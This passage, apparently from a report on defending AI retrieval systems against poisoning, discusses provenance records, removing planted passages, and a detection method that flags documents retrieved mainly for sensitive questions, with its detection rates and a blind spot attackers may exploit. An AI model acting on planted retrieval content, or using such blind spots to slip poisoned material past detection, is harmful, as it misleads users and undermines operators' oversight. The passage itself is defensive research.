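Records of who added each passage, and when, make clean-up faster. Removing the planted passages undid nearly all of the damage in Dahal and Xiong's experiment, but the operator first has to find them. Thornton tested flagging documents that the system retrieves almost exclusively for sensitive questions. At a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 retrievals, this found 67% of poisoned documents in a Wikipedia corpus and 17% in a corpus of security discussions. The method doesn't depend on how a passage is written, but the operator has to decide in advance which questions are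 sensitive, and an attacker may target an ordinary one.
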